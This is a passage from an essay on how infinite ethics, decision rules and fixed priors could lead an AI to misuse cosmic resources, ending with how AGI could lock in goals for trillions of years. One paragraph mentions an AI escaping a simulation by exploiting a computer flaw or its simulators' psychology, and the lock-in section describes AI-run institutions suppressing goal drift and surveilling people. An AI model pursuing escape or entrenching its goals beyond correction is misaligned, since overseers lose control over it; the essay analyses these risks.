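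Expansionism can even favour a change that makes infinitely many people worse off and nobody better off. Suppose every third room in Hilbert's hotel has a happy guest with welfare 1, and the other rooms have guests with welfare 0. The manager rearranges the same guests so that two out of every three rooms have happy guests, but the move lowers each happy guest's welfare to 0.9. Average welfare per room rises from 0.33 to 0.6, so expansionism ranks the new arrangement as better.

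Defenders of expansionism reply that comparing people without regard to their positions leaves too many worlds unranked. Bostrom suggests that some aggregative views might accept sensitivity to position as a fairly minor concession, since they could still give everyone equal status and use ordinary sums in finite worlds. Carlsmith says expansionism is probably his current favourite, despite the problem of the planets.

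Even expansionism fails to rank some worlds. If every location to the left of some point has a value of −1 and every location to the right has +1, the total stays negative when we start counting far enough to the left and positive when we start far enough to the right. The rule also needs a way to match locations in one world with locations in the other, which may not exist if the worlds have different numbers of dimensions. An AI that gave some probability to several kinds of space-time could face this matching problem in many decisions.

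### Average value per region

Suppose we divide the value inside the sphere by the sphere's volume and let the sphere grow. If the result approaches the same number from every starting point, we can use that number as the world's value. It is an ordinary number, so an AI can multiply it by probabilities. For the immortal's days, the same method gives averages of 2.5 and 2.

As with average utilitarianism, finite changes don't change this average, so the AI would again be paralysed. It would also see no improvement if welfare levels of 1, 2, 3 and so on each rose by 1, because the average is infinite before and after. For the sequence 1, −3, 5, −7 and so on, the average alternates between 1 and −1, so it has no limit.

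Tarsney and Thomas offer average utilitarians a method that avoids this paralysis by valuing each added person at their welfare minus the average welfare in the rest of the universe. But an AI that used this method could leave its galaxies empty rather than fill them with good lives, if it estimated that average welfare elsewhere was even higher.

Using the average also leads to fanaticism if infinite worlds with a positive average rank above every finite world, as Bostrom thinks an aggregative view would require. The AI would then give up any finite good for a slightly higher chance of such an infinite world.

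### Hyperreal totals

Hyperreal numbers can represent both the size of an infinite total and a finite change to it. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, develops an approach that he suggested to Bostrom in 2004. A world's value is the hyperreal number defined by its list of running totals, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on defining an infinite number called ω:

| Value at each location | Running totals | Hyperreal total |
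|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 1, 4, 9, 16, … | ω² |

These numbers can also be used to calculate expected values. Suppose one plan certainly produces a world worth ω + 2, while another has a 20% chance of producing a world worth ω and an 80% chance of one worth ω + 3. The second plan is better because its expected value is ω + 2.4. The method satisfies Pareto, and a world's total doesn't change when finitely many locations exchange values. An AI that cultivated a galaxy worth 100 would raise the total by exactly 100.

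Some totals depend on an arbitrary choice. One hyperreal is larger than another if its list is larger at "almost all" positions. Being larger at all but finitely many positions is always enough. Other comparisons depend on the choice of ultrafilter, a mathematical rule that specifies which infinite sets of positions count as almost all. For example, the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. If the odd-numbered positions count as almost all, the sum is ω/2 + ½, and if the even-numbered ones do, it is −ω/2. An AI could therefore judge the same world infinitely good or infinitely bad, depending on which ultrafilter it uses.

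Nobody can fully specify an ultrafilter, so programmers could not give an AI a complete one. Ord's answer is to accept only conclusions that hold for every ultrafilter. For example, adding 7 to one term of that sum raises the total by 7 whichever ultrafilter is used. With this restriction, the method ranks sequences exactly as an older economic rule does, placing one above another if its running total eventually stays ahead. Unlike that rule, it can also measure how far ahead one sequence is.

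The order of addition matters too. If we add up the St. Petersburg game flip by flip, each flip contributes 1 and the game is worth ω. If we instead go through the possible payoffs 1, 2, 3, and so on, only the powers of two contribute, and the game is worth about log₂ ω, a far smaller infinity. An AI choosing between the game and an infinite line of people valued at 0.9 each, or 0.9ω in total, would choose the game by the first calculation and the people by the second.

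On either calculation, the AI would give up 20 billion galaxies to play the game once with payoffs in galaxies. Its chance of winning at least that many would be about 1 in 17 billion. Ord acknowledges that the method can value a gamble more than any of its possible outcomes, and thinks we may have to accept this in infinite cases.

In space, the running totals need a starting point. Bostrom gives the example of a line of locations with values …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, …. If we start at the location worth 1 and expand in both directions, the totals are 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the world is worth 2ω − 1. If we start at −1, the same world is worth −2ω + 1. Ord agrees that the method needs a privileged starting point, which our universe doesn't seem to have. He says the method needs much more work before it could apply to realistic physics.

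An AI that used hyperreals could also give up one infinite good for a tiny chance of a larger one. Ord suggests that Dyson's civilisation, which hibernates for longer and longer periods, might be worth only about log ω. A one in a trillion chance of constant flourishing forever is worth ω divided by a trillion, which is infinitely more. The AI would therefore choose that chance over the certainty of endless good lives, even though the people living them might not notice the hibernation.

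Ord accepts that the method is fanatical. He points out that very large finite values raise similar problems, and he suggests limiting what morality demands, so that an agent is sometimes allowed to choose a worse option. But an AI that always maximised hyperreal value would never use that permission, so its designers would have to build in the limit separately.

### Weighting locations by simplicity

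Another approach gives more weight to locations that can be picked out with shorter descriptions. The weights add up to a finite number, so an infinite population can have a finite total value. *On infinite ethics* calls this simplicity-weighted utilitarianism. Carlsmith had heard people discuss it but could not find it written up.

Suppose people live in rooms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and their welfare is weighted by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If everyone has a welfare of 1, the weighted total is 1. The weights have to shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. Carlsmith's example halves the weight with each extra binary digit in the room number, but each extra digit also doubles the number of rooms, so those weights add up to infinity.

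If no location can hold more than a fixed amount of value, the total can't exceed a fixed limit. An AI could then rank every world and use ordinary expected values, without paralysis or infinite stakes. But if the person in room n could have a welfare of 2ⁿ, each room would add 1 and the total would be infinite again, so doubling everyone's welfare wouldn't change it. Some supporters reply that the locations should be moments of experience, and that there may be a limit to how good a moment can be. Carlsmith doubts that we know enough about experiences to rely on this.

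The weights favour some people even in a finite world. Under the weights above, moving four happy people from rooms 101–104 to rooms 1–4 makes their welfare count about 10³⁰ times as much. If the people in rooms 1–4 have a welfare of 1 and everyone in the infinitely many other rooms has −1, the weighted total is still positive, at 15/16 − 1/16 = 0.875. An AI could therefore accept infinite suffering in exchange for four good lives in low-numbered rooms. It might spend a galaxy's resources making a few good lives easier to describe while neglecting people elsewhere. The weights also depend on the language used for the descriptions, and the approach doesn't determine which language is correct.

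### The extended decision rule

Bostrom's extended decision rule applies to acts under uncertainty and doesn't try to rank all infinite worlds. For each act A, the AI calculates

P(∞⁺ | A) − P(∞⁻ | A)

P(∞⁺ | A) is the probability, given act A, of a world with infinite good and at most finite bad. P(∞⁻ | A) is the probability of a world with infinite bad and at most finite good. The AI chooses the act for which P(∞⁺ | A) − P(∞⁻ | A) is largest. If several acts tie, it chooses the one with the highest expected value assuming the universe is finite.

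Suppose an AI must choose between cultivating its galaxy and abandoning it. For either act, it assigns a probability of 5% to infinite good, 2% to infinite bad, 83% to a canonically infinite universe and 10% to a finite one. Both acts score 0.03 (0.05 minus 0.02), so the AI compares their values in the finite case. Cultivating is worth 100 there and abandoning is worth 0, so the AI cultivates and avoids paralysis.

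If the AI concludes from a far-fetched theory that abandoning the galaxy would raise the chance of infinite good by one in ten quadrillion, the rule requires it to abandon the galaxy. In Bostrom's version, an equally small improvement justifies an act that is certain to devastate a million human species. Larger finite stakes would not change the choice, because the AI considers them only to break ties.

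The rule also treats all canonically infinite worlds alike. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith tests a very similar view by comparing two such worlds. In one, infinitely many people live in bliss forever, but each gets a speck of dust in the eye once. In the other, infinitely many people are tortured forever, but each gets to lick a lollipop once. Both worlds contain infinite good and infinite bad, so each adds nothing to the score. An AI that followed Bostrom's rule would give up the blissful world for a near-certainty of the torture world plus a tiny chance of a world containing one slightly happy, immortal lizard. Carlsmith considers this worse than fanaticism.

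#### Whether opposite possibilities cancel out

Defenders of the rule might reply that remote possibilities cancel out, because for every story in which abandoning a galaxy leads to infinite good, there is an equally likely one in which it leads to infinite bad. The AI could then ignore both and decide based on ordinary considerations.

The rule requires the cancellation to be exact. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 such pairs of stories, and the true probabilities in each pair are equal. If each estimate has an independent random error of about 10⁻¹⁵, the errors in all 2,000 estimates typically combine to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the rule would base the decision on that error. Considering more stories would increase the typical error, to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² with a million pairs.

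Many pairs of opposite possibilities wouldn't be equally likely. For example, far more people have reported a god who rewards kindness than one who punishes it. Bostrom adds that any imbalance might come from the slightest hunch, which is an even worse reason for a huge sacrifice than a firm belief.

Treating very small differences as ties would again make the AI ignore effects that are small but real. It would also bring the AI closer to "infinity shades", the rule of leaving out infinite possibilities altogether.

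#### Whether infinite stakes favour ordinary good conduct

Defenders of the rule could instead argue that the possibilities favour sensible behaviour rather than cancel out. Perhaps the likeliest route to infinite value is that our descendants discover new physics and use it to create infinitely many good lives. Ending hunger then seems more likely to help than genocide, because a decent and educated society is more likely to survive, make the discovery and use it well. Bostrom calls this an empirical stabilising assumption, and thinks the rule might not have very radical practical results if it holds.

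The assumption is more reassuring for people today than for an AI that controls 20 billion galaxies. Such an AI might already be secure and well informed, so helping others could do little to raise its chance of discovering new physics. If converting one more inhabited galaxy into laboratories and computers raised that chance at all, the rule would require it. This is true even if, as MacAskill points out, extra resources for such research would help less and less, as long as they still help slightly. The AI would leave people their galaxies only if that raised the chance of infinite good by at least as much.

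Even if the rule led to ordinary good conduct, it would imply that genocide is wrong mainly because it makes infinite value slightly less likely. Bostrom doubts that this could be the real reason.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Worlds it leaves unranked or treats as equal | Principle it breaks | Likely misuse of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding regions | Worlds whose locations don't match, or where the lead depends on the starting point | Pareto for people | Packs good lives more densely at any finite cost |
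| Average per region | Treats worlds with finite differences as equal; gives no answer if the average never settles | Pareto for people and places | Neglects reachable galaxies because they can't change the average |
| Hyperreal totals | Sums that depend on the ultrafilter, unless someone picks one | Neutrality when infinitely many people trade places | Gives up a certain infinite good for a tiny chance of a larger one |
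| Simplicity weights | None, if each location's value has a limit | Neutrality, even in finite worlds | Favours lives that are easy to describe and neglects the rest |
| Extended decision rule | Treats all canonically infinite worlds as equal | Pareto in infinite worlds | Spends everything on tiny changes in the chance of infinite good |

If an AI is certain that its effects are finite, it makes little practical difference whether it ranks worlds by expanding regions or by hyperreal totals, because both rules reduce to adding up the value the AI creates or destroys. Once the AI gives some probability to creating a universe or running a computation forever, the two rules could lead it to use the same galaxies very differently. An AI that had made one rule permanent because it worked well in finite cases might discover only then that the choice mattered.

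## Ignoring infinite and unknown possibilities

Each of the main rules for ranking infinite worlds could make an AI waste resources, so its designers might prefer an AI that ignores such worlds. The AI could assign exotic possibilities a probability of zero, ignore any possibility that seems too unlikely, exclude every outcome with infinite value, or cap the value of any outcome. Each of these approaches can lose most of the achievable value, although ignoring exotic possibilities also has advantages.

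### Priors of zero

No evidence can raise a prior of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose one AI gives a probability of one in a trillion to the hypothesis that it could create new universes, and another AI gives it zero. Both then see a series of independent experiments, each with a result that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. After 12 experiments the first AI is 50% confident, and after 15 it is 99.9% confident. The second AI still gives it zero after a million experiments.

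An AI might give a hypothesis zero probability without anyone intending it, because the hypothesis falls outside the set the AI can consider. The best-known attempt at a prior that covers everything is the Solomonoff prior, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It represents an agent's observations as a string of zeros and ones, and treats every program that could produce the string as a hypothesis. Shorter programs get more weight, and making a program ten bits longer cuts its weight about a thousandfold. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has seen a row of zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones, so we would expect the agent to predict another zero.

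Every hypothesis in this scheme is computable, meaning a program could work out its predictions. We don't know that physics is computable, although *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the restriction by arguing that computable hypotheses cover "essentially any conceivable natural environment".

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines aliens offering to sell sealed boxes that they say can tell whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this for every program. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud still forbids the sale. Its prior covers only computable universes, so it gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero and concludes that the sample has been lucky. The box answers one question an hour, so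 six weeks of tests would produce about 1,000 answers, and coin flips would get them all right about once in 10³⁰¹ tries.

Adding such boxes to the prior doesn't solve the problem, because the new prior would give zero probability to a more powerful device that could tell whether programs using the boxes ever stop. Dai had earlier suggested a prior based on descriptions in set theory, but found that it also gives zero probability to some devices that seem very unlikely rather than impossible.

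Dai's later post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* argues that every prior has a similar flaw. For any prior, the phrase "the smallest number to which this prior gives a probability below some tiny threshold" identifies a number in a few words, so a prior that favoured everything with a short description should have given that number a higher probability. A commenter replied that the phrase doesn't count as a description, because no program can use it to find the number. Dai answered that unknown physics might allow a device that could find it.

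The story about the boxes has a good reply. In a discussion that Dai (2009) began with *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that using the Solomonoff prior doesn't require assuming that the universe is computable. The prior is meant to do at least as well as any computable way of reasoning about the universe, he argued, including the reasoning of people who believe in uncomputable physics. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* applied this argument to the boxes. A computer can follow the rule "Whenever the box indicates that a program never stops, predict that it never stops," so the prior includes that rule. A few successful tests would give the rule a high weight, and the AI in Dai's story would learn to rely on the box.

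This reply is enough for an AI that cares only about its own future observations. But suppose the AI cares about how many good lives exist, and uncomputable physics would let a machine run infinitely many of them. The AI could predict every reading on the machine's display and still have no hypothesis on which those lives exist, so it would see no reason to build the machine. Its prior could still be open-minded in Neth's sense, which requires only that it give some probability to every finite sequence of observations.

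No real machine can use the Solomonoff prior exactly, because no program can compute it. The prior also depends on the choice of programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. With enough evidence, the exact priors for different languages converge on the same predictions. But Neth argues that the computable approximations a real AI would need don't always converge. Two AIs could then keep making different predictions from the same evidence because their programmers chose different languages.

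### Probability cutoffs

An AI could instead keep exotic hypotheses but ignore any with a probability below one in a million. Suppose it considers ten thousand mutually exclusive ways that new physics might provide unlimited resources, and gives each a probability of one in ten million. It ignores them all, although the chance that one of them is true is 10,000 × 1/10,000,000, or one in a thousand. It would have kept them if it had combined them into a single hypothesis, "some new physics provides unlimited resources".

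Ordinary outcomes have the same problem. Each sequence of 20 coin flips has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, so an AI that considered each sequence separately would ignore every possible result. The AI has to group outcomes before it applies the cutoff, and the rule doesn't determine how to group them.

Small risks also add up over many decisions. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a day, each with a one in ten million chance of destroying an inhabited planet. It would ignore the risk every time and lose a planet about once every ten days.

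Bostrom objects that no probability cutoff works. If the cutoff is high, the agent ignores the chance of a nuclear accident, but any cutoff low enough to include accidents also includes the possibility of infinite value, because a canonically infinite universe is more likely than a meltdown at any particular reactor. He adds that we ordinarily ignore a possibility when its probability multiplied by the stakes is small, not just because it is unlikely. That product is never small when the stakes are infinite.

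Sandberg and Manheim propose a less arbitrary rule, which is to ignore any probability so low that no possible evidence could overcome it. But they limit the evidence only by the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, so their cutoff is far too low to exclude any of the ten thousand hypotheses above.

The damage from a cutoff also depends on what the AI does with the hypotheses it drops. If it keeps a record of their probabilities, evidence can bring them back. A result that favoured one of them by 100 to 1 would raise its probability from one in ten million to about one in 100,000, well above the cutoff. But the AI would find such a result only by accident, because it would see no point in paying for an experiment that would be useful only if a hypothesis it was ignoring were true.

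If the AI deletes the hypotheses, their probability is zero from then on. Computer arithmetic can also round a probability to zero by accident. The standard 64-bit format can't store positive numbers smaller than about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a program that multiplied 1,100 probabilities of one half would get exactly zero. Programmers usually avoid this by storing the logarithms of probabilities instead.

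### Infinity shades

The rule of infinity shades ignores every possibility with infinite value, however likely. One argument for the rule is that our moral intuitions developed in situations where nothing infinite was at stake, so a theory that ignores infinity might match them fairly well.

Bostrom's Research Council case shows how the rule can distort an ordinary decision. A funder must choose between two groups of physicists. The Oxford group wants to explore a theory on which the universe is canonically infinite, and the Cambridge group a theory on which it is finite. Funding research does more good if the theory being studied is true. On all ordinary grounds, the Oxford proposal is slightly better.

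To put invented numbers on this, suppose the Oxford theory has a 50% chance of being true and the Cambridge theory 40%, with a 10% chance that the universe is finite but both theories are wrong. A grant does 100 units of good if the theory is true and 10 if it is false:

| | Good expected from funding Oxford | Good expected from funding Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| All possibilities counted | 55 | 46 |
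| With infinity shades | 10 | 82 |

With the shades on, the funder treats the universe as certainly finite. The Oxford theory has no chance of being true, and the Cambridge theory's chance doubles to 80%. The funder therefore supports Cambridge, and would still do so if new evidence made an infinite universe 99% likely. *On infinite ethics* likewise criticizes people who keep insisting that the universe is finite as contrary evidence comes in, and compares them to people covering their ears.

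An AI could avoid this mistake by counting only the value it causes. The infinitely many planets in the Oxford theory would exist with or without the grant, so they would no longer be a reason to set the theory aside. Bostrom thinks combining this rule with infinity shades might work better than the shades alone, because we are less likely to cause infinite value than to live in a universe that contains it. Tarsney and Wilkinson's place-by-place comparison gives a similar result without the shades.

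The AI makes the same mistake when it can cause infinite value itself. Suppose it could use up one star for a 90% chance of creating a universe full of good lives. With infinity shades, it would leave out the new universe, count only the lost star, and decline. It would also accept a process that gained it one star but had a 90% chance of creating a universe full of torture. Bostrom agrees that ignoring infinity is clearly wrong when an action is so directly linked to an infinite outcome. He suggests that someone with moderate standards for a moral theory might tolerate this flaw if we are unlikely ever to face such a case. That excuse is weaker for an AI with the resources of a galaxy and billions of years to use them.

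Bostrom also considers a narrower version, which ignores only the larger kinds of infinity. He pairs it with the idea that an agent should treat its choice as the joint choice of all its exact copies. In an infinite universe, choosing to save one drowning child would then mean choosing to save infinitely many. Everyday choices would therefore have infinite stakes, which would outweigh remote speculation about future technology. Larger infinities would upset this balance, so the agent ignores them. Bostrom expects fewer distortions from this version, because an agent's choices are less likely to be closely linked to those larger infinities.

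### Bounded value functions

A bounded value function keeps exotic possibilities in the calculation but can make them count for almost nothing. Suppose an AI values x galaxies at

v(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ

where e is about 2.718. One galaxy is worth 0.632, two are worth 0.865, five are worth 0.993, and no number of galaxies is worth more than 1. The AI can have five galaxies for certain, or a 99% chance of unlimited resources and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.99, so it takes the five galaxies.

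The ceiling affects choices about known physics too. The AI would rather have ten galaxies for certain, worth 0.99995, than a 99.99% chance of all 20 billion galaxies within reach, worth 0.9999. Small tests might not reveal this, because 1 − e⁻ˣ is almost equal to x when x is small. An AI choosing between uses of a single planet would act as though each extra bit of value counted as much as the last.

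These choices are mistakes only if the values the AI should serve have no such ceiling. Someone who wants five galaxies and hardly cares about a sixth is right to take the five. But if the AI acts for people who think each new galaxy of good lives matters as much as the last, then by their standards it has given up a 99% chance of unlimited good for five galaxies. Engineers could cause this by adding a ceiling only to make every option's expected value finite, perhaps in response to de Blanc's theorem.

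People may also want value to have a ceiling, but a much higher one. If the AI divided the number of galaxies by 20 billion before applying the formula, everything within reach would be worth 0.632. The AI would then give all of that up for a 99% chance of unlimited resources. Both AIs have a bounded value function, but they make opposite choices about most of the affectable universe.

A limit on how bad outcomes can get is harder to defend. If the AI treats misery the same way, five galaxies of misery are worth −0.993 and unlimited misery is worth −1. It would prefer a 99% chance of unlimited misery to certain misery in five galaxies. Many people who accept a limit on how good things can get would reject that choice.

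### Larger universes and unfamiliar beings

An AI could avoid all of these errors and still miss most of the value at stake. Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* warns that an AI might overlook its influence on richer universes, miscalculate the expected value of using that influence, have no sound way to value what those universes contain, or fail to find the best way to affect them.

Suppose an AI's value function counts healthy human brains, and it defines a brain as a certain arrangement of cells. The AI gives a 10% chance to a richer universe whose inhabitants have rich and happy experiences but contain no cells or even atoms. Its value function returns zero for that universe, so the possibility doesn't affect its decisions, even though the AI gave it a fair probability and put no ceiling on its value. A looser definition could cause the opposite mistake, and the AI might use the resources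 of whole galaxies to help complicated patterns that feel nothing.

The possible ways of influencing a richer universe differ greatly. If someone there is simulating our universe, an AI might get out through a flaw in the computer or by exploiting the psychology of the people running it. They might also release it out of kindness, or because they want company. An AI that thought only of attacking the computer could ruin its chances with simulators who would have let it out willingly.

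If an AI had an 80% chance of avoiding each of Dai's four mistakes, and the chances were independent, it would have a 41% chance of avoiding all four.

### Limited time and invented threats

In a comment on *On infinite ethics*, David Manheim points out that there are far more possible philosophies and objections than any agent has time to evaluate, so we need a reason to think an idea is relevant before we spend time on it. He adds that ideas attract attention either because they are plausible or because they are interesting. An exciting idea that has inspired many papers should therefore have to meet a higher standard of plausibility.

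This argument is strong for people with careers to plan and diseases to cure, but weaker for an AI that controls a galaxy. Even if the AI spent a million years thinking, it would lose very few of the galaxies it could otherwise reach, and it could send out spacecraft in the meantime. It would still have to choose which ideas to examine, but it would skip infinite value entirely only if it ranked that idea very low.

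Ignoring exotic possibilities might also protect an AI from manipulation. Suppose a stranger demands a galaxy and threatens that if the AI refuses, a power outside our universe will torture infinitely many people. If the AI maximises expected value with no upper limit on value, and thinks that complying would make the torture even slightly less likely, it will hand over the galaxy. Such threats take no effort to invent, so other people could then use them to demand even more.

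Some ways of ignoring such threats protect the AI better than others. A prior of zero works, but it prevents the AI from ever learning that a threat is real. Infinity shades make the AI ignore a threat of infinite torture, but the stranger can name an enormous finite number of victims instead. With a cutoff of one in a million, the AI refuses as long as the threat seems less likely than that. If a trick raised its estimate to two in a million, the AI would count the full stakes and hand over everything.

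A low ceiling can even make the AI easier to exploit, because the more galaxies it has, the less it values each one and the more willing it is to give one up in response to an unlikely threat. Suppose the AI values having x galaxies at 1 − e⁻ˣ, with a floor of −1 for the worst possible outcome, and thinks that giving up one galaxy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing that outcome. That chance is worth about 2 × 10⁻¹² to the AI. If it has 20 galaxies, losing one lowers its value by about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, so it refuses. If it has 30, losing one lowers its value by only 1.6 × 10⁻¹³, so it gives up the galaxy.

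An AI could also lower its credence in a claim in proportion to the number of people supposedly at stake. That would protect it from the stranger, but it would also make it reject real discoveries. If physicists found good evidence for a theory implying that our descendants could create vastly more people, the AI would have to disbelieve the theory because so many people were at stake.

A narrower defence would be never to pay in response to threats, since a reputation for paying attracts more of them. The AI could follow this policy and still investigate exotic physics that it discovered for itself. So the danger of manipulation is a good reason to distrust people who profit from a claim, but it doesn't justify ignoring infinite value in general.

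### Whether a non-zero chance is enough

Manheim's comment led to an exchange with Joe Carlsmith about whether infinite value should matter to decisions. Manheim thought the essay continued a trend of wasting time on a topic with little relevance to real choices. Carlsmith appealed to acausal influence in his reply, and also argued that physics might be wrong about how much we can affect, and that a non-zero chance of infinite influence is enough to make infinite value matter. He added that a moral theory should handle cases that never arise, since we can easily judge, for example, that an infinite heaven is better than an infinite hell.

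Manheim answered that we should require more than a non-zero chance that physics is wrong. He also distrusted intuitions about infinite cases, and compared them to a badly trained image classifier. A program trained on a few cats that are all small, black and fuzzy may fail to recognize a large grey cat and may label a small black dog as a cat. People likewise form moral rules from familiar cases and apply them to cases far outside their experience. This is a good reason to doubt any confident rule about infinite worlds, including a rule that they don't matter.

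Carlsmith doesn't think an agent has to take every conceivable possibility seriously. He accepts, for example, that a theory of choice needn't cover the "possibility" that the universe is a square circle. He treats infinite worlds differently because respectable theories in cosmology predict them, and because we can picture them and have clear views about some of them. Manheim also thinks some ideas deserve no attention, but he and Carlsmith disagree about whether infinite value is one of them.

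People may give infinite value too high a probability for a cutoff to exclude it. In a comment on *The Upper Limit of Value*, Manheim's forum post announcing his paper with Sandberg, a reader put the chance that physics is wrong about finite limits at more than 0.1%, and thought that far too high to dismiss. Manheim replied that physics would have to be wrong in very specific ways. An agent that bet on this would also have to neglect an enormous finite value that is almost certainly real.

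Under the other copy, *The upper limit of value*, a commenter suggested that black holes might give birth to new universes, so an agent could create infinite value by making more black holes. Manheim objected that we couldn't control what those universes contained. The commenter replied that doubling the number of black holes would still double the number of new universes, each with endless descendants. On the related idea that we might influence people who are simulating us, Manheim conceded that if there is any chance of this and we care about total value, all the expected value depends on that possibility.

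That concession makes the dispute more about whether to maximise expected value than about physics. Sandberg and Manheim argue that the usual reasons for maximising it don't apply here. A person might prefer $100 for certain to a 60% chance of $200, although the gamble is worth $120 on average. If they expect many such offers, gambling every time makes more sense, because the wins and losses even out. But the laws of physics either allow infinite value or they don't. If they don't, every attempt to find it will fail, so an AI that devoted a thousand galaxies to the search wouldn't get a thousand independent chances. This justifies some caution about long shots, but it doesn't show that a 10% chance, or even a 0.1% chance, should count for nothing.

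Sandberg and Manheim also mention the moral parliament, a proposal for handling uncertainty about which moral view is right. Delegates for each view bargain as they would in a legislature, so no view can decide the outcome just because it implies infinite stakes. If an AI gave 5% of the seats to views that give weight to infinite value, their delegates might win a modest research budget and leave most of the galaxies for other uses. The method helps with uncertainty about morality but not about physics. If an AI were sure that value has no upper limit, and unsure only whether new universes were possible, its parliament would have no delegates for other views to restrain it.

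Carlsmith and Manheim would give people today fairly similar advice. Carlsmith says he would be nervous if someone quit a job preventing pandemics to help humanity break out of a simulation. He thinks the best response for now is to help our civilisation become wiser and more capable, and to let our successors deal with infinity. But he doesn't expect them to decide that the subject is too confusing to bother with, and thinks they may be horrified at how casually we treated infinities. An AI in control of a galaxy could be one of those successors. If it had inherited our habit of ignoring infinite value, it would leave the question to someone else despite having the time and resources to answer it.

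## Lock-in when the future of the universe is uncertain

An AI that had inherited our habit of ignoring infinite value could still drop the habit later, unless lock-in preserved it. The value lost would depend on how long the lock-in lasted and what the AI could have reached in that time. Nobody can test a lock-in over a million years, so estimates of how long one could last rely on computer engineering, the record of natural disasters and a lot of guesswork.

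### How an AI could keep a goal for a trillion years

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that a goal could last this long. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that with AGI, an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

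The institution first has to preserve its goal exactly. Past rulers could leave only written instructions, and we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas that new technology has created. An institution with AGI could store a mind that understands the goal and start up a fresh copy whenever a new question arises. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

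Stored minds decay unless something repairs them. If each bit in a computer's memory has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on any given day, a single bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. But if the computer keeps five copies of every bit and resets them each day to the majority value, an error gets through only when at least three of the five flip on the same day. A petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) then has a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without an error. With seven copies of each bit, the chance of any error in the same data over a trillion years is about 5 in a trillion.

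This protects against independent faults, but a meteor would destroy all seven copies at once, so the institution needs to keep its data in several places. If each site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrecked on any given day, and the surviving sites replace it within a day, the chance that six sites are all wrecked on the same day at some point in a trillion years is about 0.04%.

Storing a goal exactly doesn't stop an AI from changing its goal as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting AIs to a state that the institution has tested thoroughly, and having less experienced copies supervise those that need to learn a lot. Copies could also vote on important decisions. If 11 copies each have an independent 10% chance of their goals drifting, the chance that a majority drifts is about 0.03%.

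The institution also has to stay in power. Past regimes fell because leaders died, soldiers changed sides, foreigners invaded or new technology gave their rivals an advantage. A world government staffed by loyal AIs could avoid most of this. It would not depend on human soldiers or workers, and it could assign an AI to watch every person on Earth, though Finnveden and colleagues doubt this would be necessary. It would mainly have to stop rivals from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for space.

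They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that an institution could give AIs the right goal and exclude every source of drift. They are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long without changing at all. Over billions of years it would have to leave Earth and might meet aliens who were already stronger. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

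### Locking in a state, a goal or a rule

Suppose an AI locks in a state of the world by filling the Milky Way with good lives and permanently forbidding anyone to go further. If physicists later find a way to create new universes, the AI has to forbid that too, however good those universes would be.

An AI that locks in a goal has more freedom to change its plans. If its goal is to create as many good lives as possible, it can start with planets and switch to new universes when it learns how to make them. It can correct mistakes about physics this way, but not mistakes in the goal itself. New physics may also make the goal's meaning unclear. If the AI discovers that infinitely many people already exist, "as many as possible" no longer determines what it should do. Finnveden and colleagues consider such shifts in the meaning of concepts especially hard to handle. A goal of doing whatever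 certain people would want after long reflection is more flexible, but it only lets the AI adopt conclusions that those people would reach.

Locking in a rule or prior about exotic possibilities can spoil even a good goal. If infinity shades are locked in, the AI that wants as many good lives as possible could learn how to make new universes and still leave them out of its calculations. If its prior is fixed at zero, it would never believe that new universes were possible. A fixed prior above zero does less harm as long as the AI keeps updating on evidence, but it might stop updating. Forethought imagines a religious zealot who edits their own mind so that they can never doubt their faith, and an AI could similarly make itself unable to revise its views on physics.

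Precautions against drift could also lock in a rule that nobody meant to make permanent. Suppose an AI studies infinite value for a thousand years and concludes that the institution should spend half its galaxies on creating new universes. The copies that check its work haven't studied the subject, so they may see the conclusion as drift and reset the researcher. A vote wouldn't help if every copy started with the same mistaken prior, because voting only removes errors that differ between copies. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would suppress changes that come from learning and reflection, as well as changes almost everybody would want to prevent.

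A very cautious institution could go further and use simple AIs to screen out any argument that made its other AIs disagree, or stop doing philosophy altogether. Finnveden and colleagues point out that this could preserve values that would be rejected on reflection. Infinite value would probably be among the first subjects excluded, because plausible principles such as Pareto and neutrality contradict each other there.

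In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests making short commitments and renewing them. His examples are a one-month pause in AI development and a temporary world constitution that lasts a year. A rule for infinite cases could have an expiry date too. One commenter objected that a series of ever longer constitutions might gradually lead to lock-in, which seems right if each renewal makes the next one harder to refuse.

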